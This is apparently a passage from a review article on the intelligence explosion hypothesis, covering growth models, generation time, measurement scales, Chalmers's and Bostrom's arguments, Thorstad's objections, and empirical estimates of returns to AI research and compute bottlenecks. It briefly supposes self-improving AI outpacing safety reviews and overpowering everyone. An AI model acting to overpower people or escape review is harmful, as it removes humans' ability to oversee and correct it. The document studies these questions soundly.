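Such a function could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from their colleagues' results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that this form covers only a narrow range between exponential growth and an asymptote, and that slightly stronger diminishing returns would move growth outside that range. He gives it more than a footnote only because he goes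 on to consider how long each round of improvement takes.

### Generation time

The growth equation assumes that every gain goes back into research at once. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners hardly notice. In AI research, each step can last months or years.

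If improvements in the worked example with p = 1.5 take effect only once every three months, A is about 18 after two years, when the continuous curve reaches infinity. A is about 1,700 after three years and about 400 billion after four. The steps delay the runaway growth. They also remove the asymptote, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. There would also be no asymptote if the generation time shrank to a day and then stopped shrinking.

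Ord proves that growth in steps has an asymptote only if A grows without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the generations take half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and A reaches infinity by the end of it even if each generation adds only 1. If they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A.

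The speed explosion that Chalmers described has an asymptote because each doubling of computer speed halves the next generation time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but the system probably has little room to improve if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

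Li and colleagues reached a similar result with different mathematics. In their model, an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, rules out an asymptote at any value of r. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A would double about every 6.4 months, still far faster than exponential growth. They caution that their proof depends on where the delay enters the equation and does not cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback.

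These results remove the infinity from the hypothesis, but most of the danger remains. Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth accelerates, but only until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then becomes exponential, at a much faster rate than before the explosion, and slows as AI approaches some ceiling. How fast progress becomes depends on how far the generation time can fall, and how much AI improves overall also depends on how high the ceiling is.

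Generation time also makes the hypothesis easier to test, because AI companies can record how long their training runs and development cycles take without first defining intelligence. Ord suggests requiring them to report these times. If AI did more and more of the research but the time between generations did not fall, that would be evidence against the most explosive versions of the hypothesis, though each generation might still bring larger gains than the last.

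### Efficiency, labour and intelligence

Replacing L with CA is valid only if A measures efficiency. In that model, AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more able than the first one, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

He regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But he also gives a reason their estimates might be too high. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as mathematics and programming. Even if a system trained this way became infinitely efficient, and so had in effect unlimited computing, it might remain below the human level at work whose quality nobody can score.

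Forethought tries to bring intelligence back in by counting a gain in capability as one doubling if it increases the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This requires an exchange rate between more researchers and better ones. For routine programming, evaluators could count how many copies of an old model match one copy of the new one. But there is no finite exchange rate if the new model finds a proof that no number of old copies would ever find, which is the kind of gain Good had in mind.

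Measuring intelligence directly would remove the need for the exchange rate, but people don't agree on what to measure. Most tests record what share of a set of tasks a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so if two systems reach the same score, the one that needed less data is more intelligent. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found the same lack of an agreed measure when they looked for the point at which self-improvement becomes sustainable.

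Zhang and colleagues took the idea from von Neumann, who proposed in the late 1940s that machines below a critical level of "complication" can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones, perhaps explosively. Von Neumann said he had no adequate name for this quantity and described it as "the potentiality to do things". Zhang and colleagues say that no single measure of it exists for language models, so they ask instead whether a system can represent and modify its own workings. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement. Researchers can still test particular changes on particular tasks, as they do now.

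Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need to choose a scale for measuring progress. Ord's example is chess, where players have Elo ratings and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, so the same progress can correspond to different values of p, depending on the scale.

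Ord shows that if either a measure or its logarithm goes to infinity at some date, so does the other. But whether growth outpaces every exponential can depend on which of the two is used, since the logarithm of an accelerating quantity may grow steadily. Ord's result is therefore of limited help, because hardly anyone expects a real asymptote, and the acceleration that people do worry about depends on the choice of scale.

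Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord compares this with the average time a machine runs between failures. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its time between failures would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. It could still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, such as learning continually on the job.

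Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by how much time it saves, which avoids the problem of scale. For example, two equally good laboratories might start from the same system, one with AI researchers and one with only humans. If the automated laboratory takes two months to build a system that the human one takes 20 months to match, it is ten times as fast. Evaluators only need to know when the two systems are equally good, so it makes no difference whether they measure ability in Elo points or odds.

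This works only up to the level that the human laboratory can reach in a reasonable time. Beyond that level, researchers have to estimate how long humans would have taken. The estimate depends on how they extrapolate past progress, which again depends on the choice of scale. Researchers can therefore measure intelligence well enough to test for an early acceleration of AI research, at least on tasks with clear results. An explosion that had gone far past human ability would be much harder to measure, though perhaps easier to notice.

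### Telling acceleration from steady growth

No set of measurements over a limited range can prove or exclude an asymptote, because its existence depends on how f(A) behaves as A increases without limit. Ord would treat a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. Near the threshold, a difference in the exponent p too small for any realistic test of AI ability to detect can also change the outcome. With p = 0.999, A eventually grows like the thousandth power of time and never reaches infinity, while with p = 1.001 it has an asymptote.

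Growth rates can also mislead. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an observer might think growth was hyperbolic. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year, but the curve would have no vertical asymptote. Forethought calculates that with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year even though its growth rate fell throughout, so a year of very fast growth would not settle whether the process was accelerating.

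Even a long record of growth may not show whether the trend will continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and put its asymptote on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. The hyperbola fitted the past well but was little help in predicting the future, because the conditions that had produced the trend changed.

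Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and the observer sees every one. The observer knows the initial rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next during an explosion, and accepts a 5% chance of error. For AI software, the initial doubling time is about 4.5 months and p is 1.39.

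The answer depends heavily on the size of the improvements. If each one makes the software 1% better, the observer needs 130 of them, which take about six and a half months on average and leave about ten months before the asymptote. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months and leave less than two months on average. With tenfold improvements, the observer needs five and would typically know about eight days before the asymptote.

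Real observers are worse off because they see only model releases and published papers, not every improvement, and they have to estimate the initial rate. Li and colleagues also show that if the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations can reliably detect it, because a slight enough acceleration looks the same as steady growth. Anyone testing the hypothesis this way therefore has to decide beforehand on the smallest acceleration that would count.

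## The philosophical arguments for and against the hypothesis

Philosophers who took up the hypothesis around 2010 had no records of AI systems doing AI research, which are needed to test for acceleration, so they argued from what people already knew about machines, evolution and the way research slows down. Chalmers and Nick Bostrom made the best-known cases for an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replied that neither of them adequately supports his assumptions about growth. Thorstad's arguments mostly show that nobody has given good reason to believe the hypothesis, rather than that it is false or not worth studying, so they are compatible with doing more research.

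### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will arise has three premises, each qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

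The extension premise is that human-level AI will be followed by AI more intelligent than any human. This depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produced the first human-level AI. They can usually improve programs and learning algorithms. Brain emulation may not be extendible in this way, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers's other example is ordinary reproduction, which people cannot easily improve to produce more intelligent children.

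The amplification premise is that machines more intelligent than humans will lead to superintelligence. Good's argument for this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. According to the thesis, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The thesis rules out gains that halve with each generation, which would make intelligence level off.

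The thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. Programming ability might explode without much improvement in science or diplomacy, a weakness that is easy to miss when the argument is stated in terms of "intelligence".

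Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were defeaters, especially a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to prevent it. Among the obstacles within the argument itself, he considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious. He replied briefly that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. He added that even if returns did diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

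Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because by "soon after" he means within decades. If superintelligence arrived fifty years after human-level AI, he might be right, but few people would call it an explosion. The proportionality thesis doesn't specify the timing, so for that he relies on a separate assumption that machines more intelligent than humans would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

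### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. He wrote the rate of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the quality-weighted design effort going into the system), and R is recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). Progress is fast when people or machines put in a lot of effort, or when the system is easy to improve.

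Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and people. He expected it to rise further after the crossover, his term for the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, shows how far an ordinary company is from this point. Google's staff might spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches. If Google made searching 10% faster, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

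He also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A human-level AI could quickly read much of what people have written, its owners could buy it more hardware, and its software might have lacked only a single insight. He concluded that the step to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

In his main numerical example, a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months under constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to capacity. The system then begins to contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. The first row of the table shows the result from the crossover, where the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined. The other rows start from the same point and differ only in how recalcitrance changes.

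| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In the first case, intelligence would become infinite at 18 months. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends mainly on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, changes as the system improves. An observer could learn little about that from the first doubling.

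### Benthall on the limits of prediction

An early objection focused on recalcitrance alone. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) pointed out that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth becomes linear, as in the table's last row. He also wrote, incorrectly, that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expects it for better diets, drugs that improve thinking and, eventually, emulated brains, but he does not expect it to stop AI in time.

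Benthall's more original step was to replace "intelligence" with one task, prediction, on the grounds that a system can't become much more intelligent without predicting better. He modelled an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new data. Such an agent can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
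- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concluded that an agent cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting its own algorithms and must look for more hardware and data, which may become harder to find.

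These limits are real, but Benthall's argument doesn't show how far away they are. A system that approximates Bayes's rule poorly might improve enormously before reaching perfect accuracy. The point about prior beliefs also applies less well to an AI that designs a successor, because it can test several designs on data. Different designs learn some patterns more readily than others, which amounts to having different priors. AI companies also give their systems more chips and data over time. Benthall's argument is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion in an isolated program, but it doesn't settle whether one could occur in a whole laboratory.

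Benthall says twice that his argument is not decisive, but he still concludes that people worried about the future of AI should shift their attention from an intelligence explosion to control of data and hardware. That doesn't follow, because his method of estimating recalcitrance one task at a time is a way to investigate the hypothesis, and he recommends it as more tractable than general speculation.

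### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines would then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controlled humanity's future. He gives five reasons to doubt that growth would last that long.

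Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. Very few things have grown at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude, so he thinks advocates should have to give many excellent reasons. In a discussion under *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, one reader objected that the world economy has followed roughly this pattern over the very long run, so its continuation would not be extraordinary. The two sides disagree about what to compare AI with. Even if Thorstad's comparison is the better one, his first reason shows only that advocates have to provide the evidence.

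The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. He accepts that machines would cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge researchers must master. But he doesn't think AI researchers would escape the problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

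New ideas probably do get harder to find, but this does not show that progress would slow down. With full automation, as in the earlier example with β at 0.5, the workforce can grow faster than the work gets harder. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement, but the growth of the workforce compounds over the same cycles. He also notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* states the condition that AI must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find, and whether it would is a question for measurement.

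Thorstad then argues that one bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the algorithm can never become more than ten times as fast. New chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and software that researchers have refined for decades may have little room left for improvement. The arithmetic is correct, but he moves from saying that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth to saying that it is enough to halt an explosion, which is a much stronger claim. In his own example, research could still become almost ten times as fast. The objection would be much more damaging if most of the work of AI research, rather than a tenth, couldn't be sped up.

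The fourth reason concerns physical limits. Engineers have made transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Any route to better AI will eventually run into limits like these. Chalmers had already conceded this, but argued that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit of what physics allows, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just there. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a 2012 paper, also considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound. It defines an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time, which a finite bound would rule out. Intelligence could still climb steeply to a bound far above the human level, so limits are an objection to an explosion only if they come early.

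Thorstad's last reason for doubting the hypothesis is that performance grows more slowly than inputs. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invites advocates of the hypothesis to suggest a better measure that shows exponential gains.

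This is easy in chess, because steady gains in Elo points are also exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But it isn't very helpful, since Thorstad can fairly reply that an explosion doesn't require better odds at chess. It requires more or better AI research, which doesn't have to come from more intelligent machines. The reader who objected under *Summary* made this point too, describing something close to Ord's "labour explosion". Thorstad's performance figures do little to rule out that possibility, although it could still be stopped by scarce computing power or by ideas becoming harder to find.

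The five reasons overlap, so they should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. Many of the bottlenecks are physical limits, and performance might lag behind its inputs partly because good ideas are getting harder to find.

Thorstad is inconsistent about how much he has shown. He writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", adding in the published article that others may disagree. But he also writes that his reasons do not make an explosion physically impossible and only oblige its advocates to produce strong arguments. In a working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In 2024 he called them "undersupported" and recommended low credence, wording that fits his arguments better.

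### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom meet the burden

Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is the strongest part of his paper. Chalmers needs returns to hold up through many generations, but his only example is Turing, who worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. That example is almost no evidence about later returns. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

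Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Thorstad replies that it isn't clear Turing's machines could design anything. Current AI systems can, so they offer a better example, though it would still have to cover more than one generation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a November survey of research on recursive self-improvement, still treats it as an open question whether gains in the ability to improve AI compound from one generation to the next.

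Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance into three groups. Emulated brains, more data and better hardware would bring real improvements, but Bostrom doesn't show that these would continue long enough to reach superintelligence. The hope for one decisive insight, or for a sudden shift to general reasoning, mostly restates the hypothesis. The historical argument from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is historically inaccurate.

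*Superintelligence 6*, a guide from within a community that took Bostrom's book very seriously, reaches a similar verdict. It reconstructs his chapter as a ten-step argument, including the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The guide argues that developers would probably have used up the gains from more data and hardware before AI reached human level, and that such gains could come only once in any case. It does not say the conclusion is false, "just that the case here seems insufficient".

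Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's historical argument is only half right. Bostrom assumed that computing had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But the economists measured the effort needed for a given percentage improvement, whereas Thorstad and Bostrom both define recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. By 2014, eighteen times the effort was therefore adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so recalcitrance by that definition had fallen by a factor of roughly 165,000. This is a smaller fall than Bostrom assumed, but it would still be enough for hyperbolic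 growth if effort rose in proportion to capacity and if intelligence were the same thing as the number of transistors.

Thorstad denies that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, and this is one of his stronger objections. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware, each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, so an eighteenfold rise in the effort needed for each doubling is an eighteenfold rise in recalcitrance. The same record can therefore support either side, depending on how intelligence is measured, and Bostrom gives no reason to prefer the scale his argument requires.

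Thorstad says he covers every detailed suggestion in Bostrom's chapter for low recalcitrance and high optimisation power, but nearly all the reasons he examines concern recalcitrance. This leaves a gap in his criticism because, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought that rising effort alone could produce a fast or moderate transition. Thorstad addresses this only indirectly, by noting that constant recalcitrance would give at most exponential growth, perhaps at a modest rate. Even so, neither Bostrom nor Chalmers gives a good reason to expect returns to hold up for as long as the strong version of the hypothesis requires.

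### Objections to studying it at all

Thorstad's paper opens by citing a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". The complaint is an argument about how researchers should spend their time, and it could succeed even if the hypothesis were quite likely. But it requires comparing what they would learn from studying an intelligence explosion with what they would learn from other research, and Thorstad's five reasons don't include that comparison. He thinks doubts about an explosion should affect priorities in philanthropy and policy, but he also suggests topics for further work, including which routes to general AI are the most plausible.

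Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, comes closer to an objection to research. He concluded that some ideas of a singularity are implausible or incoherent, and that the "pulp" versions are not scientific hypotheses. A prediction too vague for any observation to count against it is a poor subject for research, even if much might depend on it. Growth equations with measurable exponents avoid this objection, and Eden thought the debate had "barely begun".

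### The weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. Both predict rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but the weak version doesn't require the most demanding assumptions about growth. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is harder to attack. They also use data on machine learning and a new mathematical model to defend the stronger growth assumptions.

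*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Most of Thorstad's objections are less convincing against the weak version. It claims less, so it needs less evidence. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Physical limits may be too distant to matter, and if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research as a whole could still become almost ten times faster. Bottlenecks remain a serious problem if they take effect immediately, for example because every new idea has to wait for scarce computing power.

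Ord and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) both consider a tenfold speedup, which would already be alarming. A six-month safety review would then span what is now five years of progress, and the system under review would be long out of date by the end. But the claim "nearly as worrying" needs its own argument. Slower or smaller gains would give governments and competitors more time to respond, and Thorstad argues that without an explosion it is harder to explain how AI could overpower everyone else.

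Whether the weak version counts as a singularity depends on what its advocates include in it. Eden defined a singularity as acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together, and the weak version involves at most acceleration. The discussion under *Summary* shows why people disagree about the other two. One participant thought a few days of explosive growth would be enough, because humans would no longer be the most intelligent agents and could not foresee what came next. Another replied that acceleration that soon stops is like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which had an impressive result but was hardly a break in history.

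The words "weak" and "strong" add to the confusion. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses "weak singularity" for machines that exceed human intelligence and "strong singularity" for intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time. Slow progress could produce a weak singularity in that sense without any acceleration.

A burst of self-reinforcing progress that packed several years of advances into a few months would still be an intelligence explosion even if it then levelled off well short of superintelligence, but a one-time speedup from AI that did not feed on itself would not. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws the line in a similar place, using "intelligence recursion" for AI systems that design their successors and "explosion" only when this process is fast enough and doesn't quickly level off. The distinction also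 affects what the evidence can support. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, much of what advocates of the weak version predicted would have happened, but Thorstad could still be right about the strong version.

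## Estimates of diminishing returns, computing limits and other brakes

Thorstad and the people he criticises disagree mainly about whether AI would improve faster than AI research gets harder. Several groups have tried to answer this with data. Most estimate the returns to research effort, r, which measures how fast AI software improves relative to how fast research effort grows. For fully automated research to accelerate, r has to be above 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and some cross it when the researchers change one assumption.

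### Counting papers and counting staff

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured progress using earlier estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance had fallen, and effort by counting the papers published in each field.

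Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large. The 90% credible interval, which contains r with 90% probability if the model is right, was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Even these wide intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them, but including every vision paper would add a lot of irrelevant work. The estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research, which Ho and Whitfill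 consider unrealistic. They hope that r, as a ratio, is more reliable than the two numbers that make it up.

They also estimated r without using papers. Between late 2022 and 2025, by their figures, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. OpenAI spent roughly two-thirds of its research money on compute, so they gave compute two-thirds of the weight in measuring research effort. On these figures, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. But this method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

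The biggest difficulty is that "effort" in these estimates combines researchers and experiments, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers multiplies while the stock of chips stays the same. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill work out the effect using Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula in which extra labour always helps, but helps less if compute doesn't grow with it. Compute has two-thirds of the weight, so they cut every estimate to a third. This lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.9, which made an explosion look likely, to 0.4 to 0.6, which makes it look unlikely. Even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07.

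Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that more statistics of this kind would settle much, and would prefer experiments. They also point out that economists built the underlying model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is far outside the conditions in which the model has been checked.

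### Whether researchers can replace chips

The cut to a third depends on how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating the elasticity of substitution from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough AI researchers could make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more chips. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, it is exactly 1.

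Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. If that is right, r does not need to be lowered to account for limited compute, and a software intelligence explosion remains plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so the relevant input became the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of a unit of compute fell, but the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do with things they can't do without. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is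 impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional AI researchers would be useless without more near-frontier experiments. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

More efficient software would reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't remove the bottleneck if frontier runs become more efficient by the same proportion. Learning about large systems from small experiments might remove it. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But that is a one-time gain, and progress would accelerate only if AI kept getting better at such extrapolation.

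The data are too weak to say which version is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over time, the frontier estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

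The more favourable estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Software progress can still accelerate a great deal when compute and research labor are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. That rules out unbounded acceleration, but a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. The exact value of the elasticity therefore matters as much as whether it is above or below 1.

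### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues work out most concretely what the favourable estimates would mean. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4, and assume that AI does all the research. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, the next doublings would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

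The tenfold speedup requires r to stay at 1.4 while software improves more than 350-fold, and the effective number of AI researchers to grow in proportion to software quality. Compute and data must also not become bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues state that the result holds only if no other bottleneck emerges, which is a demanding condition. With Ho and Whitfill's reduction for fixed compute, the same calculation gives successive doubling times of 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, so progress slows from the start. Whether to expect the tenfold speedup therefore depends largely on the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

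Training time also limits how short Ord's generation time can become. By the end of the year and a half, software would be doubling in quality every two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. The improvements would therefore have to reach the AI researchers without a months-long training run each time. Developers might keep improving the same model after its main training, or find ways to train a new one much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but have no direct evidence of how much either could help.

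They also list reasons why r might differ from the historical estimates. Companies were adding compute rapidly during the period those estimates cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but only small ones when they use little. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower.

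Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training stage, better tools for AI agents, and any extra benefit from having smarter researchers rather than more of them. Including these could make r higher. The estimates may also measure the wrong thing, because they are based on how much computing power developers need to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much they need to run one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

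### More researchers than research can use

Full automation would also suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error.

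The usual models imply that each doubling of the research workforce would speed up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already was. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test one change before deciding on the next. In AI research, too, some calculations have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and extra researchers help only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results.

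In Trammell's model, progress depends on the number of researchers or on what he calls parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer. This technology consists of tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

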